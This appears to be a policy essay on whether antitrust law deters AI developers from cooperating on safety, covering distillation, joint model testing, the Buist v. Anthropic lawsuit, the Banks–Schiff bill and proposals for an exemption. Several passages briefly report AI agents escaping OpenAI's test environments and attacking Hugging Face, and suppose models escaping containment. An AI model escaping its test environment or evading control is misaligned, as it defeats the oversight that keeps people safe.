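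This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that researchers often give up. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" were unlikely to allow much cooperation, or even communication, between ordinary employees of different developers. The next year OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, even though they had received no new guidance and the agencies had withdrawn the old guidelines on collaboration.

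Many of the people giving evidence on this question also have an interest in the answer. The Just Security article discloses that its authors drafted their own legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the Banks–Schiff bill. Developers would benefit from an exemption whether or not they need one, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls their request for one a ruse. Saying "our lawyers won't allow it" is also a polite way to refuse a competitor. The Just Security article accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too.

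Cybersecurity offers a precedent from sources with less of a stake in the answer, but it is weaker than its supporters suggest. In their 2014 statement, as quoted by Brookings, the agencies wrote only that some companies "may be hesitant" to share information about threats because of legal advice. Just Security presents this as a finding that some companies were hesitant.

Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, gave the most specific testimony. It concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed information about Chinese companies deceptively distilling their models on a large scale. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped reduce that lead to four to six months.

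Someone copying AI models through distillation might send some questions to Claude and the rest to ChatGPT, so no single company can see the whole pattern. Developers could compare suspicious accounts, the networks behind them and coded versions of the questions. According to Just Security, Meserole said antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and had kept them from discussing a joint response.

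This is better evidence than a general complaint because Meserole named a specific conversation that did not take place. The companies also had little commercial reason to avoid it, since copying hurts all of them. Their lawyers' caution is understandable because account information is customer information, which the 2014 statement does not cover, and a joint decision to cut off certain customers could look like a boycott. Still, Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from more legal protection.

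His account also appears to conflict with an April 2026 Bloomberg report, mentioned by Semafor, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together against Chinese copying. Both can be true if the companies compared signs of distillation without planning a joint response. In that case, the law would have narrowed their cooperation without stopping it.

### Cooperation that went ahead without an exemption

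The Forum is an example of rivals sharing information on threats and incidents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The agencies had withdrawn their collaboration guidelines about three months earlier, so losing the guidelines did not stop the members from signing. But signing does not show how much they have shared since, and cautious lawyers can limit sharing to almost nothing even under a broad agreement.

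Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Forum. Antitrust law probably does not explain SpaceXAI's absence, since six of the largest technology companies and AI developers have joined. It is a more plausible explanation for start-ups, which can less easily afford the legal advice, but they may also lack the time or an invitation.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, an example of joint testing and research. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the other could test how the models themselves behaved. In August they published the results, including unflattering ones. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with simulated misuse, and OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions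 in one test of factual accuracy.

The companies had limited the legal risk by choosing models already on sale, so they revealed no launch dates. They may have had commercial reasons for this choice too. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. A company that worries about competitors studying its public model will worry more about an unreleased one, even if antitrust law doesn't apply.

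Project Glasswing, in which companies use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security holes, is also joint research. The 2026 talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mainly about a voluntary common standard and certifying the auditors who would check compliance. There is no clear example yet of certification that decides who may release a model. There is also no clear example of a pacing agreement, unless the companies' public statements in September amounted to one.

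AI companies seem to consider a coordinated slowdown legally riskier than discussing standards. OpenAI said the talks needed no waiver, yet AI companies later asked for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360. The request is weaker evidence that they would slow down if allowed to, because asking doesn't commit them to doing so.

### What officials have said

American officials have mostly encouraged safety work that stops short of pacing. According to Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested on 17 September 2026 that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety. Perfil reports that he also invited developers to bring him concrete concerns, which none had done by then. Lawyers had evidently not stopped the three companies from talking to one another, and the companies had not felt a need to consult the department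 first.

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption, and he took a similar position in office. When the New York Times asked him in 2024 whether news organisations could work together against misinformation, he said the law did not forbid efforts to improve safety "under the right circumstances". But he added that safety need not come at the expense of competition, and a company's lawyers still have to assess whether the circumstances are right.

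Omeed Assefi, who ran the division before Woodward, was less reassuring. When Semafor asked him in April about the reported work against distillation, he would not comment on it directly but said his staff monitored such collaboration. He was open to "creative solutions" but promised to crack down on unlawful cooperation. A lawyer advising a developer that week would probably have recommended less cooperation.

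Woodward and Kanter may well be right about the law, but their views may not remove the fear of antitrust suits, because neither can speak for private plaintiffs. Four private plaintiffs went to court the day after Woodward's remarks.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit*. The plaintiffs are Florida attorneys Charles Buist and Nick Spetsas, another lawyer named Cheyenne Hunt, and California resident Christine Bullock. They want treble damages, an order stopping the alleged agreement, and a jury trial.

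The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They describe Amodei's September essay as the offer and the public support of Altman, Musk and Hassabis as the acceptance. Stan quotes their claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and contains no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses.

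According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That admission would help the plaintiffs show that slowing down was against a company's interests unless it expected its rivals to do the same.

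They also treat Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as proof that the companies understood they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If courts accepted this reasoning, companies would learn not to ask whether a plan is legal, which would make the Justice Department's invitation less attractive.

The plaintiffs claim that slower model improvement harms subscribers by giving them less for their money. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

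Plaintiffs' first difficulty will probably be proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that competing there might bring in quick money but would not be right. The Supreme Court ruled against the subscribers. Each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, so the complaint did not make an agreement plausible.

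The AI executives' statements are more explicit, but they may still fall short of a commitment. None of the executives named a model that would be delayed or a limit on anyone's computing power. Altman's remark about not waiting for a waiver is also more ambiguous in full than in summary. The Associated Press reports that he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, then said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He could have meant that OpenAI would go ahead with common safety measures rather than a joint slowdown. At this stage, though, a judge should generally resolve such ambiguities in the plaintiffs' favour if their reading is reasonable.

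The plaintiffs also have to show what the agreement changed. They sued six days after the essay, which left little time for anyone's subscription to get worse. OpenAI had already paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Holland & Knight, and Fortune reports that it paused training again after more agents escaped in September. OpenAI can argue that it would have paused both times whatever its competitors did. The plaintiffs have a better chance of winning an order against future conduct, because they would need to show only a threatened loss.

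The plaintiffs' public statements don't always fit their claim for damages. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private companies control safety, and Hunt complains that the companies have agreed not to compete on safety standards. A subscriber who lost money because AI improved too slowly has a different complaint from one who fears it is unsafe. The companies will probably point this out, although the mismatch would not excuse an illegal agreement.

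The companies' legal position also has serious weaknesses. They cannot rely on their safety motives if a court treats the agreement as a naked limit on output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also held private talks for weeks. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand messages and notes from those talks. A single exchange about release dates could matter more than all the public posts. The reported talks did not include SpaceXAI, so the case against it rests more heavily on Musk's endorsement of the essay.

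SpaceXAI has tried to leave the case by asking the court to separate it from the other defendants and by invoking arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute, usually one customer at a time. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). The judge has since refused to separate the company from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November. Neither the dispute nor the ruling addressed whether the companies had agreed to slow down.

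Arbitration clauses could decide whether such lawsuits are worth bringing, because they can prevent subscribers from suing as a group. If a $20-a-month subscription loses 5% of its value for six months, the subscriber loses $6, or $18 after trebling. Hardly anyone would sue for that amount alone, but millions of subscribers suing together could expose a company to a very large award.

Two other Californian cases suggest that AI companies cannot count on arbitration. On 22 October a federal judge refused to order arbitration in a dispute over automatic renewal of Grok subscriptions because the sign-up page had not displayed the terms clearly enough (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration*, 2026). ChatGPT users who sued Microsoft over its cloud contract with OpenAI also avoided arbitration, but the judge dismissed their antitrust claim (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit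 Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

Developers can also face lawsuits for failing to slow down. In November four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the groups rely on a Californian law against unfair competition. If the court ordered a halt, the companies would not need an agreement with one another to stop. Even without an order, the lawsuit gives each company another reason of its own to be careful.

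### Legal fear or commercial reluctance?

Antitrust law seems to deter pacing more clearly than it deters other kinds of cooperation. Executives have said they want pacing and their companies have asked for legal protection, but none has announced a joint limit. Enforcers would add that the law is meant to discourage rivals from limiting output. The next clearest case is a joint response to distillation, because it would serve the companies' commercial interests, yet Meserole described a conversation they had avoided.

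A coordinated delay for government testing might be another example. The government has asked for a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models before release. An article in Just Security suggests that several companies might want to allow more time but fear falling behind competitors if they do so alone, and that antitrust concerns would probably stop them from coordinating. The article does not name a company that proposed this and dropped it on legal advice.

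The evidence that antitrust risk holds back cooperation is much weaker for technical warnings, tests of public models and voluntary standards. Developers have cooperated on all three without an exemption. *Buist* has not obviously changed this. Six days after the plaintiffs filed the suit, The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still hoped to launch their standards body by early 2027. But lawyers may have limited what the companies tell one another in ways that outsiders cannot see.

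The best evidence of whether antitrust risk holds back cooperation would come from companies' internal records. A developer could count the joint safety projects its staff proposed over two years, and how many its lawyers rejected, delayed or cut down. It could give an independent researcher the totals and the general reasons without sharing the legal advice. If lawyers stopped 30 of 40 projects, that would be strong evidence of deterrence. A new exemption would probably achieve little, however, if managers dropped most of the projects before any lawyer saw them.

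Lapses in the 2015 Act offer another test. The Act has lapsed twice and could lapse again in December. It protects warnings about cyber threats but not about biological ones. Suppose the Forum's members normally exchange 20 cyber warnings and 10 biological ones a month. If the cyber warnings fell to five during a lapse while the biological ones stayed at 10, fear of legal risk would be the most likely explanation. If neither number changed, the missing protection probably mattered less than its supporters think. However, the second lapse was too short to reveal much, and companies might keep sharing during a lapse if they expect Congress to renew the Act retroactively.

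Researchers could also look at which safety-testing methods developers withhold from the public as well as from rivals. Publishing such a method carries little antitrust risk if the publication contains no commercial plans, so antitrust law is a poor explanation for withholding a method that would be harmless to publish. This approach works badly for distillation, because a published list of warning signs would also help copiers avoid detection.

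Woodward's invitation could also provide evidence. A developer that fears the law could bring him a specific plan, such as a shared list of accounts suspected of distillation. If the department approved the plan and the companies still did not carry it out, they would have to explain what else was stopping them. They could cite private lawsuits, a reason that *Buist* has made more believable than it was in the summer.

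## Should there be explicit legal cover, and in what form?

Antitrust law probably deters only some safety cooperation, but the loss could still be serious if that cooperation includes a pause that would have prevented a disaster. Supporters of an exemption want to remove that risk. Critics think the largest developers would use an exemption to protect themselves from competition. A well-drafted law could meet much of this criticism, but the main proposal in Congress does not, because it would let developers agree, with very little supervision, to delay AI models.

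### The case for an exemption

Felstead quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. All the developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it gains by not doing so.

Suppose two developers can each release a risky model now or spend six months making it safer. If both release now, each earns $10 billion but expects to lose $5 billion through accidents, which leaves $5 billion. If both wait, each earns $9 billion and expects to lose $1 billion, which leaves $8 billion. If only one waits, it earns $4 billion, its rival earns $14 billion, and each expects to lose $4 billion. That leaves the developer that waited with nothing and its rival with $10 billion. Each does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both end up with $5 billion when they could have had $8 billion by waiting.

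The case for an exemption depends on how an agreement affects people outside it. Each developer's incentive to break the agreement isn't enough to justify an exemption, because price-fixers have the same incentive to undercut each other. Customers lose when rivals agree to raise prices. If developers agree to make a dangerous model safer, customers wait longer for it, but they and many other people also face a smaller risk of catastrophe. Congress can weigh that benefit, but American courts may not be allowed to, given the Supreme Court's decision in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States.

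Congress can also stop private lawsuits, which agency guidance cannot. Guidance therefore gives limited reassurance to a company that expects treble damages claims.

Existing legal cover is weakest for the strictest kinds of cooperation. Suppose joint tests show that three companies' models can all escape from their test environments. The companies can lawfully tell one another how the escapes work, but they risk a lawsuit if they agree to keep the models off the market until they have fixed the fault. The law is rightly stricter about such an agreement because agreeing to delay a release restricts competition far more than sharing test results does. However, the agreement is also the step that would keep the dangerous models away from the public.

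Opponents can reply that each company could hold back its own model, as Anthropic has done to some extent. Amodei says the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). But promises companies make alone can weaken in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and thezvi writes that neither has fully provided it, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

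### Would the largest developers benefit most?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made the best-known objection at Georgetown University on 15 September. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express. In his view, the regulation would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let established companies coordinate. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

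Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which competes with the larger developers, called the request the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers and other small technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air, so its lead is worth a great deal to its owners.

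How much an exemption would help incumbents depends on what it permits. A cap on the largest training runs would mainly restrict the leaders, and a smaller developer working below the cap might catch up. A compulsory certificate would burden smaller developers more. If it cost $5 million, a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of that revenue on it, while one with $20 million would spend 25%. The smaller company would also have to trust a test that its competitors had helped write.

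Warnings about threats raise less concern. A small developer has fewer security staff than Google and would gain more from learning how another company's agents escaped, if the warnings reach everyone. Congress could therefore exempt warnings without much risk to competition and attach stricter conditions to certificates and pauses. This would answer most of Gomez's complaint but only part of Ferguson's, because large companies can also lobby whoever enforces the conditions.

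### Is existing law enough?

Many critics think developers can already cooperate enough. The Indian Express reports that antitrust experts and smaller competitors pointed to legal doctrines that allow companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks, and to the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". She was speaking about enforcement against AI companies in general, not about safety agreements, but the principle counts against special treatment for such agreements. In December 2024, Khan's FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the collaboration guidelines, which left companies to rely on existing law with less help in understanding it.

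Hanley and Rao, who call the request for an exemption a ruse, think developers can structure safety talks without one until Washington provides better leadership. Developers could, for example, ask an independent chair to invite every company that wants to come, have a lawyer check the agenda, and limit the discussion to technical faults. Each company would then decide alone what to do. This approach should work for warnings, tests and voluntary standards, which have mostly gone ahead without an exemption. It can't work for a joint pause, because companies would have to agree to stop together.

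The antitrust specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November considered this harder case. The Chamber, a business lobby group, asked them how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. They reached that position, or departed from it, for different reasons:

- One thought developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate them directly.
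- Another conceded that the lack of an exemption might discourage useful cooperation, but did not want to clutter the law with special exceptions.
- A third expected Congress to write a single rule for very different situations and get it wrong.
- A fourth preferred guidance because agencies can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a statute.
- At least one was willing to accept an exemption.

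The flexibility described in the fourth answer is a real advantage of guidance, but it is also why companies can't rely on guidance. A developer that joins a two-year testing programme needs protection that will last two years. Congress could get some flexibility by giving an exemption an expiry date. The warnings about bad drafting are more persuasive, as the bill now before Congress shows.

### Does competition make AI safer?

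The case for an exemption is weaker if competition makes AI safer. Someone who believes this can still want regulation, since public rules can set a minimum that companies compete to exceed. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, raised concerns on 17 September about the need to regulate AI companies, according to Perlman.

Competition could reduce risk in several ways. Business customers can leave a developer whose models leak their data. Companies that design their models differently are less likely to share a dangerous flaw. Competition could also keep any one company from becoming so important that governments hesitate to restrain it.

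Amodei describes another way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But he thinks commercial competition can also push companies to take fewer precautions.

Companies are most likely to compete on safety when customers or employees can see the difference and care about it. They have much less reason to compete on dangers that are hidden or that threaten other people. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during one of OpenAI's own tests, which no customer could have inspected beforehand. The benefits of competition are therefore a good reason to publish test results and to reject a broad agreement to slow down, but a weaker reason to reject a short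 agreement about a specific danger that the market has not rewarded anyone for fixing. Even under such an agreement, members should remain free to be safer than it requires.

### Felstead and the Competitive Enterprise Institute

Felstead offers Congress two options. One is to amend the statute on joint research, which does not now protect restrictions on output, to cover pauses that demonstrably reduce risk. A specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, would have to justify each pause, and the process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. Courts would judge pauses under the rule of reason, and developers would face lower damages. They would not be immune, so a court could still find an excessive pause illegal.

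His other option is an exemption for information about the risks of frontier models, based on the 2015 Act on cyber threats. This would do more to stop lawsuits but cover less conduct. He recommends that the agencies issue new guidelines with safe harbours for safety research. He also suggests that the Justice Department encourage developers to request business review letters.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, wants only guidance. In comments to the agencies in May, it proposed a safe harbour for joint work on AI security (preventing attacks on a system) and AI safety (making the system behave as intended). It also asked the agencies to update the 2014 statement to cover problems specific to AI, such as tricks that bypass a model's safeguards or data corrupted to mislead it. The group hopes voluntary cooperation will reduce the need for what it calls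 heavy-handed regulation.

The institute adopts Abbott's limits on excluding rivals and exchanging sensitive information. It would also deny protection to naked agreements on price or output, so a general pause would fall outside the safe harbour. But its safe harbour would cover work on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Developers compete to reduce these for ordinary commercial reasons, so a group might use the safe harbour to coordinate on product quality.

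### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July 2026. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a way to fight Chinese espionage and emphasises sharing threat information. News reports have mostly described it the same way. However, the bill contains two exemptions, and the second is much broader than these descriptions suggest.

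The first exemption would let companies exchange information and assistance on defined risks. These include theft of models by China and certain other countries, help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control. Companies would not have to notify anyone, but they could not use the exemption for price fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information.

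The second would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI to reduce the same risks. Before starting, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not need its approval. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that for two years they would not train any model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, because such a model might improve itself dangerously. They could start the pause the same day they sent the notice.

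The bill's safeguards for competition are weaker here than its sponsors claim. Banks's office says the bill explicitly prohibits price fixing, boycotts and other anticompetitive conduct, but that ban applies only to the first exemption. The second exemption is also not limited to members' own models, so a group that includes a cloud provider could argue that refusing to run uncertified models counts as limiting the deployment of AI. The group would still have to show that it acted exclusively to reduce a covered risk, but an excluded developer would have good reason to worry.

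The bill sets no maximum length for a pause and does not require companies to show that a milder measure would fail. Even if they prove a genuine safety purpose, the Attorney General can get a court order against the agreement by showing that it is likely to increase AI security risks overall, but not merely by showing that it harms competition far more than necessary. The notice would also be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and competitors might not know that a pause existed.

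Developers would get less protection than the word "exemption" suggests. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served other purposes. If a pause also saved each member $1 billion in training costs, plaintiffs could argue that saving money was a motive. The 2015 Act requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over protected sharing. The Banks–Schiff bill has no such rule, so plaintiffs might obtain years of internal messages before a judge decided whether the exemption applied.

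The bill has support well beyond the large developers. Banks's office lists Google, the safety group Encode AI, the conservative Heritage Foundation, and a health-sector organisation that shares information about threats. Gail Slater, who formerly led the Antitrust Division, thinks the exemption is well crafted to limit the risk to competition. Her endorsement deserves some weight, but she praised the exemption as a tool for information sharing and defence against foreign adversaries, which does not answer the objections to the provision on delays.

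Representative Bob Latta offered a similar proposal for the House's annual defence bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department. It would protect companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay but, unlike the Senate bill, would not expressly protect agreements to carry one out. Companies would lose their immunity if either agency decided that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. This gives officials more control but makes the protection less predictable, since a new administration might take a different view of the same agreement.

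Sources appear to conflict on how far the bill has progressed. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. But the Congressional Record, as reproduced by GovInfo, lists the proposal as a separate amendment to the Senate's defence bill, "ordered to lie on the table". Senators can take up such an amendment later, but the entry does not record its adoption and suggests that the exemption was not in the Senate's text at that point. Reports that the sponsors have already had it added may therefore be premature or out of date.

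The table compares the proposals. A statutory exemption would block lawsuits under American law only, and would not protect the same agreement in Europe.

| Proposal | Conduct covered | Supervisor | Smaller and foreign developers | Expiry | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felstead: amend the research statute | Joint research, and pauses after a specific safety trigger | A review process, not yet specified | No special rule | Each pause is limited in time | Still possible, under the rule of reason and usually for actual damages |
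| Felstead: exemption based on the 2015 Act | Sharing information about frontier model risks | None specified | No special rule | Not specified | Blocked |
| Felstead: guidelines and review letters | Good-faith safety research, and individual plans | Justice Department and FTC | No special rule | The agencies can withdraw them | Unaffected |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Joint safety and security work, but no naked limits on output | Justice Department and FTC | Members may not exclude rivals without a technical or investment-based reason | The agencies can withdraw it | Unaffected |
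| Banks–Schiff bill | Sharing information and assistance, and agreements to delay or limit AI | The Justice Department receives notice of delays but need not approve them | No right to join; foreign companies are probably eligible unless a government controls them | None | Blocked if the companies prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose |
| Latta amendment | Sharing information and assistance, including to coordinate delays | The Justice Department and FTC receive notice of delays, and either can end the protection | As in the Banks–Schiff bill | None | As in the Banks–Schiff bill, unless an agency finds bad faith or unreasonable harm to competition |

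### Mandatory rules instead of an agreement

Congress could also avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the same duty on each developer separately. If a statute capped the computing power of every training run, OpenAI would not need to ask what Google planned to do. The cap would also bind developers that would never have joined a voluntary agreement.

Amodei moved further in this direction in a second essay on 30 November. In September he had wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on standards and limits. He now describes that step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier more generally.

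Hot Air, which opposes the plan, summarises the first two principles. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training or release if it found the risk unacceptable, but would have to follow a defined procedure.

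According to thezvi, Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants states to be able to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he wants developers who comply with AI legislation to still face ordinary liability for the harm they cause. These positions make it harder to dismiss the plan as a request for legal privileges. Thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that it would be easy to enforce, because a developer could satisfy a reporting rule without being candid.

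David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, sees the plan very differently. He wrote in reply to the November essay that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious", as quoted by OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. According to Sacks, Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to cover models trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, although current frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more. He says a start-up that adapted a freely available 10²⁵ model would then presumably have to meet every requirement.

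Sacks is a long-standing critic of Anthropic, and the claim about its lobbying is his own. The EU uses the same threshold to identify models with systemic risk, so it would not be unusual. Still, he has a point about the effect on small companies. Congress could reduce that effect by setting a higher threshold, exempting companies that only adapt another developer's model, or adding a revenue test as the FRONTIER Act does. If Anthropic opposed all of these changes, the charge of capture would be much more convincing.

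In August Sacks also compared federal testing to the American offices that issue driving licences, which are notorious for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line while China moved ahead. Delay is a real risk. If an agency could test two models a month and developers submitted three a month, twelve would be waiting after a year. A statutory deadline would help only if Congress also paid for enough testers.

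Hot Air instead alleges that the outside evaluators have financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. Such ties would not prove that Anthropic controls the evaluators' conclusions, but a law could require evaluators to disclose their ties and could disqualify anyone with a serious conflict of interest. Similar rules would be useful under a voluntary agreement, where the companies might otherwise choose their own evaluators.

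In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose a new expert agency that would both enforce safety testing and encourage competition. An agency with both duties would have to consider how a rule affected small developers before imposing it. They also object to regulation by improvised presidential action, such as the June export controls on Anthropic's models, which the government lifted within weeks after informal negotiations. Developers and the public would find a statute easier to understand and challenge than such actions.

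The main difficulty with mandatory rules is getting Congress to pass them. Even the FRONTIER Act contains no general speed limit. In September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and permanently ban the development of superintelligence (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to Lau and colleagues.

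A general limit on AI development belongs in a law, because it affects everyone and the public should be able to vote out the people who set it. An exemption is better suited to urgent problems that lawmakers can't describe in advance. If three developers discover the same dangerous fault, they may need to act together before Congress can hold a hearing.

### What a defensible exemption would contain

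Congress could combine the strengths of these proposals in an exemption with the following clauses. The time limits are only suggestions.

1. The exemption should list the dangers it covers, such as help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. This would stop companies from describing ordinary decisions about product quality as safety work.

2. Technical warnings and joint tests should receive protection automatically, but companies should lose it if they exchange prices, sales plans or unnecessary customer information. They could still compare accounts that they suspect of copying their models. This would stop an incident report from becoming a way to share launch dates.

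3. A joint pause should require a test result or incident that outsiders can verify. It should apply only to models with the same danger and end after 90 days unless officials renew it on new evidence. Companies could not then use one accident to justify slowing down indefinitely.

4. An official independent of the companies should approve each pause after finding that no less restrictive measure would work. In an emergency, the companies could start immediately and the official would have 15 working days to decide. This would prevent them from judging their own case, as the Banks–Schiff bill largely allows.

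5. Members should be able to restrict only their own models. They should lose protection if they refuse computing power to outsiders or press customers to avoid them, because either would turn a safety agreement into a boycott.

6. Any developer that meets published criteria should be able to join, vote on standards and appeal to an independent panel, with fees that depend on revenue. Foreign companies should qualify unless a hostile government controls them. These rules would make it harder for the founders to design a test around their own products.

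7. Every standard should be a minimum. Members must remain free to test more thoroughly or build safer models, so that they cannot agree to limit their precautions as the European carmakers did.

8. Evaluators should disclose their ties to developers, and a public authority should assign them and set their fees. Otherwise companies could shop for a lenient examiner.

9. The government should publish a summary of each approved pause, including its reason and end date, while keeping dangerous technical details secret. A hidden pause would leave customers and excluded rivals unable to challenge it.

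10. Courts should promptly dismiss lawsuits over conduct that stays within the approved terms, but plaintiffs should still be able to recover treble damages for anything beyond them. If officials withdraw an approval, the change should affect only future conduct. Companies would then have no reason to stretch an approval, and a new administration could not punish them for having relied on it.

11. The whole exemption should expire after three years unless Congress renews it. Conduct that was lawful before the expiry should stay protected. Developers would then have to show that the exemption was still needed, and could not keep a special privilege simply because nobody had got round to repealing it.
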